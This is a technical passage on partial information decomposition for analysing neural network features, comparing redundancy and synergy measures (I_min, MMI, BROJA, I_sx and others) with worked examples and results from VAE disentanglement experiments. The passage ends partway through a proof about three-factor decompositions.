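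Correlation between the factors changes the result too. Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues (2017), in *Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization*, give an example with three Gaussian variables in which two sources have fixed correlations of 0.5 and 0.75 with the target, so alone they give 0.21 and 0.60 bits. If the correlation between the sources is −0.10, together they give 1.64 bits, so there must be at least 0.83 bits of synergy. If it is 0.67, together they give 0.60 bits, so the weaker source adds essentially nothing to the stronger one and the synergy vanishes.

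This matters for superposition, because a feature whose direction overlaps slightly with that of another factor is roughly a leaky sum. High synergy is therefore weak evidence that the network has computed a conjunction. A simple additional check is whether B's effect on the feature's average value depends on A. In the leaky sum it doesn't. In AND, changing B from 0 to 1 has no effect when A is 0 and raises Z by 1 when A is 1. In XOR, the same change raises Z when A is 0 and lowers it when A is 1. Unlike mutual information, however, this check depends on the scale of the activation. Exponentiating a sum leaves every atom unchanged but makes the factors' effects multiply, so B's effect then depends on A.

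Ver Steeg and colleagues regard synergy as a fault in a representation whatever its origin, and they train models to minimise it. They tested their method on images of handwritten three-letter words, using 149 English words out of 512 possible letter combinations. Letters in English words aren't independent, and methods that look for independent factors failed to isolate the characters, while the synergy-minimising method succeeded. The sources were the model's latent variables and the targets were the observed variables. They chose their synergy measure because others were too hard to compute. The result supports low synergy as a training goal, but it doesn't show that a synergistic feature has combined its factors in any complicated way.

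### UniBound and the autoencoder experiments

The bounds have had their fullest trial in the opposite arrangement, with a factor as the target and the latents as sources. Tokui and Sato wanted a score that no choice of PID measure could overturn, so they used the lower limit on unique information. For each factor, they find the latent that most exceeds all the others combined:

UniBound = average over factors A of max over latents Z of max(0, I(A;Z) − I(A;other latents)) / H(A)

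Dividing by H(A) puts discrete factors on a scale from 0 to 1. The older mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, has the same form but subtracts only the information in the next-best latent, so it misses information that several latents hold only jointly.

Tokui and Sato built two "entanglement attacks" to expose such failures. Each starts from a good representation z and degrades it by an adjustable amount α. The redundancy attack keeps z and appends a noisy rotated copy, αUz + ε, where U is a matrix that mixes the latents and ε is random noise. The synergy attack adds the mixed noise αUε to z and appends ε as extra latents, so recovering z requires both parts.

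"Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition" calculates MIG and UniBound exactly for a toy model with five independent Gaussian factors and one latent per factor, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Both scores, when not divided by entropy, start at 3.33 bits. As the redundancy attack grows stronger, UniBound correctly falls to 0, since the appended latents eventually duplicate all the information in the original ones, but MIG falls only to 3.01 bits. Under the synergy attack the two scores are identical, falling to 0.50 bits at α = 1 and towards 0 as α increases further.

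For trained networks, Tokui and Sato used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a few noisy latent variables and then reconstruct it. They compared β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and JointVAE, which differ mainly in how training discourages the latents from carrying too much information or from depending on each other. The images came from two synthetic datasets with known factors. dSprites has 737,280 black-and-white images that vary in shape, scale, orientation and horizontal and vertical position. 3DShapes has 480,000 colour images that vary in the hues of the floor, wall and object and in scale, shape and orientation. They trained each model, which had six latents, eight times from different random starts and kept the better half of the runs under each score, so the results describe fairly successful runs.

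UniBound mostly ranked the models as the other scores did, but it ranked FactorVAE differently. On dSprites, FactorVAE had a higher MIG than β-VAE but a low UniBound. The bounds on the atoms showed that UniBound was low because FactorVAE's best latent for a factor shared little information with any other single latent but a lot with the rest taken together. FactorVAE trains a second network, the critic, to detect dependence among the latents so that training can remove it. Tokui and Sato conjecture that the critic detected dependence between pairs of latents but missed it among larger groups.

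They also classified each factor in each model. They called a factor disentangled if the lower limit on its unique information exceeded the upper limits on both redundancy and synergy, a verdict that holds for any non-negative measure. They called it redundant or synergistic if the range for that atom lay clearly above the range for the other, and flat if nothing stood out. The results for dSprites were:

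| Factor | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE | JointVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | flat | redundant | flat | redundant |
| Scale | synergistic | redundant | disentangled | redundant |
| Orientation | synergistic | flat | synergistic | redundant |
| Horizontal position | synergistic | redundant | disentangled | redundant |
| Vertical position | synergistic | redundant | disentangled | redundant |

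On 3DShapes, every model except JointVAE disentangled the floor's hue, and all four encoded the hues of the wall and object redundantly. These categories came from inspecting plots without regard to error bars, so the borderline cases deserve little weight. But β-VAE's synergy and FactorVAE's redundancy contrast consistently across several factors, and a single disentanglement score would hide this difference. Making the latents more independent should reduce an excess of redundancy over synergy, which can occur only if the latents depend on each other. It may not remove an excess of synergy, which can occur even among independent latents.

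JointVAE's result may reflect one training setting. Its training pushes the latents towards a target amount of information, and more than half of that amount was dependence among the latents. When Tokui and Sato lowered the target, the redundancy fell.

They also applied the redundancy attack to their best β-VAE and β-TCVAE runs. Two older scores, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE metrics, didn't detect it. MIG fell slightly, and UniBound fell sharply. The bounds can therefore detect duplication that pairwise comparisons miss, in trained networks as well as in theory.

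### The same bound with the feature as target

None of this shows that a latent carries only one factor. Take two independent fair bits and a model with two latents, where Z₁ is the pair (A,B) and Z₂ is pure noise. For factor A, the best latent is Z₁, and the bound is I(A;Z₁) − I(A;Z₂) = 1 − 0 = 1. The calculation for B is the same. Both entropies are 1 bit, so

UniBound = ½ (1/1 + 1/1) = 1

which is full marks for a completely polysemantic latent. If Z₁ copies A instead, the terms are 1 for A and 0 for B, and UniBound is 0.5. The cleaner latent scores lower, since the model has lost B. MIG gives the same two values.

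Tokui and Sato knew of this gap and left it to future work. They thought it mattered little in their experiments because each latent was a single number or a category with three or four values, and probably couldn't carry much information about several factors. They never saw one latent chosen for more than two factors, and when one was chosen for two, the overall score was low. This reasoning doesn't apply to large networks, where polysemantic units are common.

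Testing the feature requires exchanging the roles. The feature Z becomes the target, one factor A is the first source, and all the other listed factors together are the second:

U_A ≥ max(0, I(Z;A) − I(Z;other factors))

The largest value over all choices of A, divided by the information that all the factors together give about Z, is a score from 0 to 1. A simpler score is the fraction of that information given by the best factor alone, I(Z;A)/I(Z;all factors), which equals 1 exactly when the other factors add nothing once A is known. This ratio is close to Almudévar and Ortega's minimality score, but it leaves out the part of the feature that the listed factors don't explain.

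| Feature | Transposed bound | Best factor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 1 |
| Pair | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND | 0 | 0.384 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky sum | 0.709 | 0.741 |

The transposed bound guarantees a minimum amount of unique information under any non-negative measure, but a low value is hard to interpret. It is 0 for the pair, AND and XOR, although each factor in the pair may have a full bit of unique information. It also falls when factors are correlated. If Z copies A and B agrees with A 90% of the time, the bound is 1 − 0.531 = 0.469, while the best factor's share is still 1. Only 0.469 bits are unique to A because B could have supplied the other 0.531, but the feature still encodes only A. The share is therefore the better score for deciding whether a feature encodes one variable when factors are correlated, while the transposed bound is more useful for finding out whether A's role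 is separable from that of the other factors in the data.

In both cases, grouping the other factors hides interactions among them. If Z is the XOR of B and C, and the sources are A and the group (B,C), the decomposition gives the group 1 bit of unique information and no synergy.

### Averages over many factors

In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) take another approach to handling many sources. They look for averages over the atoms that depend only on ordinary entropies and therefore have the same value under every PID measure. They have also called these averages Shannon invariants.

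Their average degree of redundancy, r̄, is the number of sources that can each supply a typical bit of the information on their own. With two sources, a redundant bit counts 2, a unique bit 1 and a synergistic bit 0. Their average degree of vulnerability, v̄, is the number of sources that a typical bit can't do without. Here a redundant bit counts 0, because either source can replace the other, a unique bit counts 1 and a synergistic bit counts 2. With the feature as target and n factors A₁ to Aₙ as sources, the formulas are

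r̄ = Σ I(Z;Aᵢ) / I(Z;all factors)

v̄ = Σ I(Z;Aᵢ|all other factors) / I(Z;all factors)

The formula for r̄ follows from counting atoms. I(Z;Aᵢ) is the sum of the atoms that Aᵢ can supply alone, so summing it over the factors counts each atom once for every factor that can supply it alone. The same argument works for v̄, except that each conditional term is the sum of the atoms that become unavailable without Aᵢ. Neither formula requires the atoms to be non-negative. The number of information terms grows in proportion to n, while the number of atoms grows faster than exponentially.

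For two factors, though, both averages are only rescaled versions of co-information. Substituting the weights gives r̄ = 1 + (R − S)/I(Z;A,B) and v̄ = 1 − (R − S)/I(Z;A,B), which always add up to 2. Like co-information, the averages can't distinguish the copy from the pair, since both have r̄ = v̄ = 1. They barely distinguish AND from the leaky sum, which both have r̄ ≈ 0.77 and v̄ ≈ 1.23. XOR has r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 2.

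With three or more sources, r̄ and v̄ can vary separately. For example, information that is available from any two of three sources but from no single one adds 0 to both. Synergy and redundancy can still cancel out in the averages. Gutknecht and colleagues describe a target with two bits, one of which is the XOR of two sources while the other appears in full in each of two further sources. This target has r̄ = v̄ = 1, the same as a target that copies one source. The averages can establish that some synergy or redundancy exists. If the atoms are non-negative, an r̄ below 1 means that some of the information isn't available from any single source, and an r̄ below ½ means that this is true of more than half of it.

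Gutknecht and colleagues apply the averages to trained networks with the neurons as sources, which shows how a layer spreads information rather than what any neuron encodes. They trained ten copies of a small classifier for handwritten digits, with activations rounded to eight levels and three hidden layers of five neurons each. During training, the information about the digit in these layers became less vulnerable, meaning that fewer neurons were indispensable to it. They then silenced one neuron at a time, and the loss of accuracy correlated with that neuron's term in v̄ (rank correlation 0.72). Training with dropout, which silenced a random neuron of one layer at each step, cut that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold. Silencing a neuron in that layer after training reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the networks trained without dropout.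 They also computed the averages for layers with up to 2,048 neurons in an autoencoder trained on faces, where a full decomposition would be infeasible.

The separate terms of a feature's v̄ are more informative than their sum. Each is the conditional mutual information used to test one factor, divided by the total. If the list is three independent fair bits A, B and C, a copy of A has terms of 1, 0 and 0, and the pair (A, B) has ½, ½ and 0. A AND B has 0.616, 0.616 and 0, while A XOR B has 1, 1 and 0. If every combination of factors occurs in the data, the number of non-zero terms equals the number of listed factors on which the feature depends, whichever redundancy measure is used. If two labels on the list always agree, however, neither adds information once the other is known. A feature that copies them then has terms of zero for both, and only its r̄ of 2 shows that the list contains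 the same factor twice.

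## How rival redundancy measures score the same features

Redundancy measures differ mainly in what they count as the same information. Most agree on features that copy one factor, but they differ more on features that carry two. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a polysemantic feature appears to store its factors separately or to combine them.

### Matching amounts: I_min and MMI

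Williams and Beer's original measure, I_min, starts from what a factor reveals about one particular value z of the feature. This specific information is

I(A;Z=z) = Σ p(a|z) log₂ [p(z|a) / p(z)]

where the sum runs over the values of A. It is the average amount by which knowing A raises the log-probability of z, over the cases in which z occurs. I_min takes the smaller of the two factors' specific informations for each value of the feature, and averages the results:

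R = Σ p(z) min[I(A;Z=z), I(B;Z=z)]

In AND, for example, knowing that A is 1 raises the probability that Z is 1 from ¼ to ½, giving 1 bit of information. When Z is 0, A gives only 0.082 bits on average, because A is sometimes 1, which makes Z = 0 less likely. B gives the same amounts, so R is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.082 = 0.311 bits. Subtraction leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

The pair Z = (A, B) shows a flaw in I_min. When Z is (1,0), knowing that A is 1 doubles the probability of that value from ¼ to ½, and so does knowing that B is 0. Each factor gives 1 bit about every value of Z, so I_min counts the whole bit as redundant, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. But A and B are independent coin flips, and they rule out different possibilities. *Signed and Unsigned Partial Information Decompositions of Continuous Network Interactions* (Milzman and Lyzinski,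 2021) reports that the most common complaint about I_min is that it treats equal amounts of information as the same information. This fault is serious for judging features, because a neuron that stores two factors separately, with both perfectly readable, appears under I_min to contain nothing specific to either.

Minimum mutual information (MMI) is simpler still, since it compares only the totals:

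R = min[I(Z;A), I(Z;B)]

MMI sets R to the largest value that the equations allow for non-negative atoms. This value equals all the information that the less informative factor gives, so that factor has no unique information. MMI can therefore never assign unique information to both factors, and if they give equal amounts of information, it assigns none to either.

I_min sometimes finds unique information that MMI misses, because it compares the factors separately for each value of the feature. Suppose that a picture shows a cat, a car or neither, with equal probability, and that a neuron's activation is 2 for a cat, 1 for a car and 0 otherwise. Let A be whether there is a cat and B whether there is a car. When the activation is 2, A gives 1.585 bits about it and B gives 0.585. When it is 1, these amounts are reversed. I_min finds 0.585 bits of redundancy, 0.333 bits of unique information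 for each factor and 0.333 bits of synergy. MMI finds 0.918 bits of redundancy, 0.667 bits of synergy and no unique information.

For the leaky sum, MMI gives R = 0.057, U_A = 1.267, U_B = 0 and S = 0.463, so everything that B adds once A is known counts as synergy. For the earlier sum with equal weights, Z = A + B + noise, MMI gives 0.466 bits of redundancy, 1.730 bits of synergy and no unique information. There is a better argument for MMI here than in the pair, although this looks like the same mistake. Liardi and colleagues cite Barrett's result that MMI, I_min and the more carefully motivated BROJA coincide when the target and two sources are single numbers with a joint Gaussian distribution, for a reason that comes from decision theory.

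### Unique information as an advantage: BROJA

BROJA is named after the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, and Griffith and Koch independently proposed the same measure. It is based on the principle that unique information in a source must give its observer an advantage in some decision problem. Bertschinger and colleagues define a decision problem as a set of possible actions and a reward that depends on the action and the target's value.

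Blackwell's theorem of 1953 reduces checking every possible decision problem to checking one condition. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) uses the theorem to show that B's observer never has an advantage exactly when A's observer can imitate B. A's observer does this by passing A through some noisy process, without looking at Z, to produce a variable with the same relation to Z as B has.

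In the leaky sum, A's observer can imitate B by multiplying A by 0.3 and adding independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.91. The result has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.275 with Z, just as B does, so it is as good as B for any decision about Z. B therefore has no unique information, even though it contributes to the feature independently of A. This works for any two single-number Gaussian sources, since adding noise can always weaken the stronger correlation to match the weaker, so MMI gives the right answer for such sources by the decision-theoretic standard.

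The theorem determines when unique information is zero, but not how large it is otherwise, as Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula for the size is

U_A = min over Q of I_Q(Z;A|B)

where Q ranges over all joint distributions of Z, A and B that have the same p(z,a) and p(z,b) as the data. Each Q is a way of recombining the factors that leaves each factor's own relation to the feature unchanged. Any part of I(Z;A|B) that some recombination can remove counts as synergy, and the rest is unique to A. In the same way, R is the largest co-information that any Q allows.

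This is the upper limit on unique information mentioned earlier. BROJA therefore gives the most unique information, and the least redundancy and synergy, of any non-negative, continuous measure whose unique information depends only on those two relations. Bertschinger and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that synergy should depend on how all three variables vary together. Under any other measure of this kind, the two relations alone would sometimes be enough to show that synergy exists.

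For XOR, the feature has no relation to either factor alone, so one permitted Q makes Z, A and B three independent coins. The whole bit disappears under that Q and is synergy. For the pair, the data's own distribution is the only permitted Q, so each factor has 1 bit of unique information and synergy is zero. (A table of examples in Bertschinger and colleagues' paper lists 1 bit of synergy for this case, but that contradicts their own proof and would make the atoms add up to 3 bits instead of 2.)

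BROJA also distinguishes the pair from the earlier coin feature (a shared coin and a match), which has the same three mutual informations. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that the atoms of independent subsystems add up, so the shared coin contributes 1 bit of redundancy and the match contributes 1 bit of synergy. I_min and MMI give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for both features.

### What critics of BROJA object to

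The main complaint about BROJA is that it can introduce a correlation between independent sources and so overstate redundancy. This happens with AND. In the data, A and B are independent, and (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) are equally likely when Z is 0. A permitted recombination replaces these with (0,0) two thirds of the time and (1,1) one third of the time. Each bit is still 1 in a third of the cases where Z is 0, so its relation to Z is unchanged. But A and B are now always equal, so neither adds anything to the other. BROJA therefore assigns no unique information to either, based on a distribution in which the feature is no longer AND, since Z is 1 in only half of the cases where both bits are 1.

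Whether the resulting 0.311 bits of redundancy are an error depends on what redundancy means. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, distinguishes source redundancy, which requires a correlation between the sources, from mechanistic redundancy, which can arise between independent sources that relate to the target in similar ways. AND has only mechanistic redundancy. A 0 in either bit establishes that Z is 0, so it's reasonable to say that the two bits can supply the same fact. This argument doesn't justify I_min's score for the pair, because there the two bits never establish the same fact.

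Liardi and colleagues also report an objection to the decision problem itself. Ince generalised the problem to a game-theoretic setting and found cases in which unique information depended on more than the two source–target relations. This weakens the case for BROJA's assumption, but it does not weaken Blackwell's result about when one source can replace another in an ordinary decision.

*Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) found a problem that matters more in practice: BROJA's redundancy and synergy can fall when the target becomes more detailed. If the pair is stored as an activation of 2A + B, the exact activation has 2 bits of unique information and no redundancy or synergy. If a researcher records only whether the activation is at its top level, the result is AND, which has less information in total but 0.311 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits of synergy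 and nothing unique. Reducing activations to "on" and "off" may therefore make separately stored factors look combined.

BROJA gives a full decomposition only for two sources, and Rauh and colleagues show that no extension to more sources keeps every atom non-negative. With more than two factors, a researcher can still compare A with all the others as a group. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that adding a factor to this group can't increase A's unique information relative to it. Leaving factors out can therefore make A's unique information look too large, but never too small.

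### Redundancy as the best common imitation

Kolchinsky uses Blackwell's ordering to define redundancy directly:

R = max over W of I(W;Z), where A's observer can imitate W and so can B's observer

Redundancy here is the information in the most informative variable W that is no more useful than either source. W can otherwise be any variable. The idea comes from set theory, where the intersection of two sets is the largest set contained in both.

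This measure gives the same redundancy as BROJA on all five test features and on the coin feature. In AND, the two bits relate to Z identically, so A can serve as W, and R is 0.311. In the pair, anything made from A carries no information about B, and anything made from B carries none about A. A variable that either observer could imitate must therefore carry no information about either bit, so R is 0.

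The two measures disagree on the cat-and-car neuron with three activation levels. A variable generated from the cat factor alone has the same distribution for cars and empty pictures, and one generated from the car factor alone has the same distribution for cats and empty pictures. A variable whose distribution could be reproduced from either factor alone must therefore have the same distribution for all three kinds of picture, so Kolchinsky's redundancy is 0. BROJA gives a redundancy of 0.252 bits, which is the mutual information between the two factors, since a picture with a cat never has a car. It also assigns 0.667 bits of unique information to each factor and finds no synergy.

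With R = 0, subtraction gives a synergy of −0.252 bits. Kolchinsky avoids this by rejecting the subtraction. The three PID equations assume the inclusion–exclusion rule for sets, in which the size of a union is the sum of the two sizes minus the size of the intersection. He argues that information need not obey this rule, and he defines union information separately, as the smallest I(W;Z) for which an observer of W could imitate both A and B. Synergy is whatever information the two sources together give beyond that. For the three-level neuron, the union information is all 1.585 bits, so synergy is zero, which seems right because the neuron only records two things. But unique information now has two versions. For A, mutual information minus redundancy is 0.918 bits, while union information minus B's mutual information is 0.667 bits. With the first version, the parts no longer add up to the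 total.

### Shared exclusions: I_sx

I_sx is a pointwise measure. It assigns redundancy to each single combination of values and then averages. Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, ask what someone could infer from the statement "A = a or B = b", where a and b are the actual values and the "or" is inclusive. Knowing either factor is enough to confirm this statement. They argue that it therefore contains exactly the information that both factors have. The redundancy is

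R = Σ p(z,a,b) log₂ [p(z | A=a or B=b) / p(z)]

The name comes from the possibilities that the statement rules out, which are those that A and B would each exclude alone.

If Z copies A, and A and B are both 1, the statement "A = 1 or B = 1" excludes only (0,0). Two of the three remaining combinations have A = 1, so the probability that Z is 1 rises from ½ to ⅔, a gain of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The other combinations of A and B give the same value, so the measure assigns 0.415 bits of redundancy between A and B to a feature that ignores B. Because B alone gives no information about Z, R + U_B must equal zero, so U_B is −0.415 bits.

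The table lists the atoms in the order R, U_A, U_B, S. For all of these features, MMI gives the same values as I_min, and Kolchinsky's redundancy, with the other atoms found by subtraction, gives the same values as BROJA.

| Feature | I_min and MMI | BROJA | I_sx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.415, 0.585, −0.415, 0.415 |
| Pair | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.415, 0.585, 0.585, 0.415 |
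| AND | 0.311, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.311, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.123, 0.189, 0.189, 0.311 |
| XOR | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.585, 0.585, 0.585, 0.415 |
| Leaky sum | 0.057, 1.267, 0, 0.463 | 0.057, 1.267, 0, 0.463 | – |
| Shared coin and match | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.415, 0.585, 0.585, 0.415 |

I_sx has no entry for the leaky sum because its factors are continuous. Any exact value of a continuous factor has zero probability, so the statement "A = a or B = b" needs a convention for weighting its two halves, and the weights depend on the units. Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024) add the two probability densities in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*. They advise rescaling first if, for example, one source is a height in centimetres and the other a height in feet. The leaky sum's two factors have the same distribution and don't need rescaling,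 but the resulting integral has no simple closed form.

Of the measures in the table, only BROJA gives the pair the decomposition most people would expect and distinguishes it from the coin feature. I_min gives 1 bit of synergy to both the pair and XOR. I_sx gives 0.415 bits of synergy to the copy of one factor, the pair and XOR, so its synergy can't show which of these three features combine their factors. It also gives less synergy to AND, which does combine its factors, than to the copy.

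### Negative atoms as misinformation

Ordinary mutual information is never negative, but the pointwise terms it averages can be. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014) explain in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* that a term is negative when an observation makes an outcome seem less likely and the outcome happens anyway. They call such an observation misinformative, even though it is true.

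Makkeh and colleagues read the negative atoms of I_sx in the same way. In XOR, if A and B are both 1, Z is 0. The statement "A = 1 or B = 1" excludes (0,0), the only other combination with Z = 0, so the probability of Z = 0 falls from ½ to ⅓, and log₂(2/3) is −0.585. The other three combinations give the same value, so the redundancy is −0.585 bits. Learning that A is 1 returns the probability of Z = 0 to ½, so A's 0.585 bits of unique information cancel the misleading shared part.

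A negative redundancy doesn't mean that the recipient is reasoning badly. Makkeh and colleagues imagine a channel that sends true either-or statements in which one half may be false. If both halves were always true, the recipient could learn to bet against the misleading statements, or could work out A and B if told that both halves were true. In the imagined channel, the message "A = 1 or B = 1" is equally likely to come from (1,1), (1,0) or (0,1), so the best guess is that Z is 1, which is right two times out of three. The average in I_sx includes only the occasions when both halves are true, and on those the guess is wrong.

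This gives the sign a coherent meaning, but it makes the other atoms harder to interpret. Neither factor alone provides any information about XOR, yet each has 0.585 bits of unique information about it, the same amount as for the pair. Those bits only offset misinformation in XOR, whereas in the pair they are part of what the feature actually encodes about the factor. The two features differ only in R, so it would be a mistake to interpret the unique atoms without the redundancy.

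The decomposition is more useful if researchers report its two components separately. Makkeh and colleagues write the pointwise redundancy as an informative part minus a misinformative part:

log₂ [1 / p(A=a or B=b)] − log₂ [1 / p(A=a or B=b | z)]

They prove that all atoms are non-negative within each component. The informative part doesn't involve the feature at all. For two independent fair bits it is always 0.415, 0.585, 0.585 and 0.415, whatever Z is, and only the amounts subtracted from it vary:

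| Misinformative part | R | U_A | U_B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0.292 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.104 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This explains why the copy, the pair and XOR have the same net synergy, since it comes entirely from the factors, with no misinformative synergy to subtract. The misinformative atoms distinguish these features much better. In each row, they add up to H(A,B|Z), the uncertainty about the factors that remains once the feature is known. The copy leaves B completely unknown, the pair leaves nothing unknown, and XOR leaves one bit that either factor would resolve. Even the coin feature differs from the pair here, because its redundancy is 1.415 bits of informative redundancy minus 1 bit of misinformative redundancy.

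Finn and Lizier's older pointwise measure, I_PM, from which Makkeh and colleagues developed I_sx, behaves worse. For each combination of values, it subtracts the smaller of the two factors' misinformative parts from the smaller of their informative parts. This gives a plain copy of A 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information from A, −1 bit of unique information from B and 1 bit of synergy. Milzman and Lyzinski compared I_PM with I_min as ways to find interacting variables in simulated networks. The atoms of I_PM tended to be large whenever a predictor had high mutual information with the target, whether or not the predictors interacted. I_min rarely gave such false positives, but it seemed to miss real interactions in the simulations. The 0.415 bits of synergy that I_sx gives the copy look like a milder form of I_PM's fault.

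I_sx was designed for other purposes. Makkeh and colleagues wanted a measure that changes smoothly with the probabilities, so that a network could be trained to increase or decrease an atom by gradient descent. I_min and MMI take a minimum, which has kinks where the two factors give equal amounts of information. I_sx has no such kinks, handles any number of sources, and gives a value for each single sample. It also follows a chain rule, in which the redundancy about a feature with two components is the redundancy about the first plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known. This is why the copy and the pair have the same redundancy. Once A is known, the statement "A = a or B = b" is already true and gives no information about B.

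### Two more measures, and the range for AND

Two other measures are designed to avoid the correlation that BROJA introduces between independent sources. Ince's I_ccs (common change in surprisal) is also pointwise and can also produce negative atoms. It counts a combination of values as redundant only if each factor alone, both factors together and the pointwise co-information all have the same sign. I_dep, from James and colleagues, compares distributions that keep some of the pairwise relations among Z, A and B but are otherwise as random as possible. A's unique information is the smallest increase in information about Z from adding the relation between A and Z.

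Both agree with BROJA on the copy, the pair and XOR. For AND, the definitions in Liardi and colleagues' review give the following atoms:

| Measure | R | U_A | U_B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min, MMI, BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| I_sx | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| I_ccs | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| I_dep | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.270 |

The redundancy varies almost fourfold, and half of the measures give positive unique information while the others give zero. All of them assign A and B equal roles and include some synergy. A researcher could report those two results without defending a particular measure, but claiming that each factor provides unique information about an AND feature would require rejecting BROJA.

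### A neuron that responds to either of two things

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one that activates for cats or for cars. If its activation has only two levels, the neuron is closer to encoding "cat OR car" than to encoding the two variables as a pair, since someone who sees that it is active can't tell which of the two is present.

For independent fair bits, swapping the labels 0 and 1 in both factors and in the feature turns OR into AND. None of the measures above depends on the labels, so each gives OR the same atoms as AND. Under BROJA, a neuron active for cats or cars has no unique information about either, and 62% of its information is synergistic, the same as for a neuron that detects red squares. A rule that identified polysemantic features by unique information from two factors would flag the pair but miss the cat-or-car neuron. A rule that treated high synergy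 as a sign of a meaningful conjunction would wrongly accept that neuron.

The symmetry between OR and AND is exact only when each factor is present half of the time, but their scores stay close when the factors are rarer. If A and B are independent and each is present in 10% of cases, BROJA classifies 60% of the information as synergistic for OR and 58% for AND, with no unique information in either. The probabilities p(z|a,b) distinguish the two, because OR is active when only one factor is present and AND is not.

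## Why no measure can meet every requirement

Measures of redundancy give different results for features like AND partly because their inventors wanted them to have different properties. Researchers have stated these properties as formal requirements, often called axioms, and have proved that some of them contradict one another. No formula can therefore meet them all, so anyone who chooses a measure also chooses which requirement to give up.

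### The requirements

Two of the three requirements that Williams and Beer proposed are self-redundancy and symmetry. Self-redundancy means that the redundancy of a single factor is its mutual information with the feature. Without it, the atoms might not add up to quantities such as I(Z;B|A). Symmetry means that the order of the factors makes no difference. Without it, a verdict could depend on whether colour or shape was listed first.

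Their third requirement, monotonicity, has two parts. First, adding a factor to a comparison can't increase the information that all the factors share. I_sx breaks this rule when it assigns 0.415 bits of redundancy to a copy of colour, although shape provides no information about that feature. Second, adding a factor that determines one already in the comparison, such as a duplicate, doesn't change the shared information. Liardi and colleagues report that one recent measure, I_do, assigns unique information even to identical sources, so listing the same label twice could make a clean feature look as if it carried two factors.

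Most researchers also want non-negative atoms, because a negative amount of information is hard to interpret. If atoms can be negative, a positive unique atom no longer shows that a factor is informative by itself, as happens when I_sx is applied to XOR.

The identity property requires that when a feature records two factors exactly, their redundancy about the feature equals the mutual information between them. For example, if colour and shape are fair bits that agree 90% of the time, their redundancy should be 0.531 bits. Independent identity is a weaker version that applies only to independent factors, whose redundancy must be zero. Measures without this weaker property, such as I_min and MMI, can assign redundancy to independent factors. Kolchinsky considers the weaker property natural but isn't convinced by the stronger one.

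Invariance under relabelling means that the atoms depend only on probabilities, so recording four activation levels as a to d instead of 0 to 3 doesn't change them. The target chain rule, which I_sx satisfies, requires the redundancy about a whole feature to equal the redundancy about its first component plus the redundancy about its second once the first is known. Mutual information satisfies the same rule, so people expected redundancy to satisfy it too. Without the rule, a researcher can't analyse a group of neurons one at a time and add up the results.

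Under the Blackwell property, a factor has no unique information about the feature exactly when someone who sees the other factor instead could do at least as well in every decision about the feature. A measure without this property may assign a factor unique information even when seeing it instead of the other factor would never improve a decision, or assign it none when it would.

Finally, continuity means that a small change in the probabilities causes only a small change in the atoms. Kolchinsky's measure isn't continuous. Suppose a feature records both A and B, and the two always agree, so its redundancy is 1 bit. If they instead disagree in 1% of cases, and all four combinations of their values occur, the redundancy drops to 0 under Kolchinsky's measure but only to 0.919 bits under BROJA. A few labelling mistakes could therefore reverse the test's result.

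### The lattice for three or more factors

Most of these requirements are compatible when there are only two factors. With three, the atoms are more complicated because information may be available both from one factor alone and from a combination of the other two. Williams and Beer labelled each atom by the smallest groups of factors that can supply it. For factors A, B and C, the label {A}{BC} means the information is available from A, or from B and C together, but not from B or C alone. A label never contains both {A} and {AB}, since B is unnecessary if A is enough.

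| Labels | Where the information is available |
|---|---|
| {A}{B}{C} | From each factor alone |
| {A}{B}, {A}{C}, {B}{C} | From either of two factors alone, but not from the third |
| {A}{BC}, {B}{AC}, {C}{AB} | From one factor alone, or from the other two together |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | From one factor alone, but not from the other two, even together |
| {AB}{AC}{BC} | From any two factors together, but from no single factor |
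| {AB}{AC}, {AB}{BC}, {AC}{BC} | From either of two pairs, but not from the third pair |
| {AB}, {AC}, {BC} | From one pair only |
| {ABC} | Only from all three together |

These are the 18 atoms for three factors. Four factors have 166.

The labels form a lattice, in which one label lies below another if each group in the higher label contains a group from the lower one. Information at the lower label is therefore at least as easy to obtain. For example, {A}{B} lies below {A}{BC}, because anyone who has both B and C has B. The redundancy between A and the group (B,C) is the sum of the atoms at {A}{BC} and at every label below it, which are {A}{B}, {A}{C} and {A}{B}{C}. If a measure gives the redundancy for every label, we can start at the bottom of the lattice and find each atom by subtracting the atoms below it from the redundancy at its label.

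### Three one-bit parts in a two-bit feature

Rauh and colleagues showed that, with three factors, a measure can't have both non-negative atoms and the identity property. Let A and B be independent fair bits, let D be their XOR, and let the feature record all three. D adds nothing to A and B, so the feature has four equally likely values and contains 2 bits of information. The proof has three steps:

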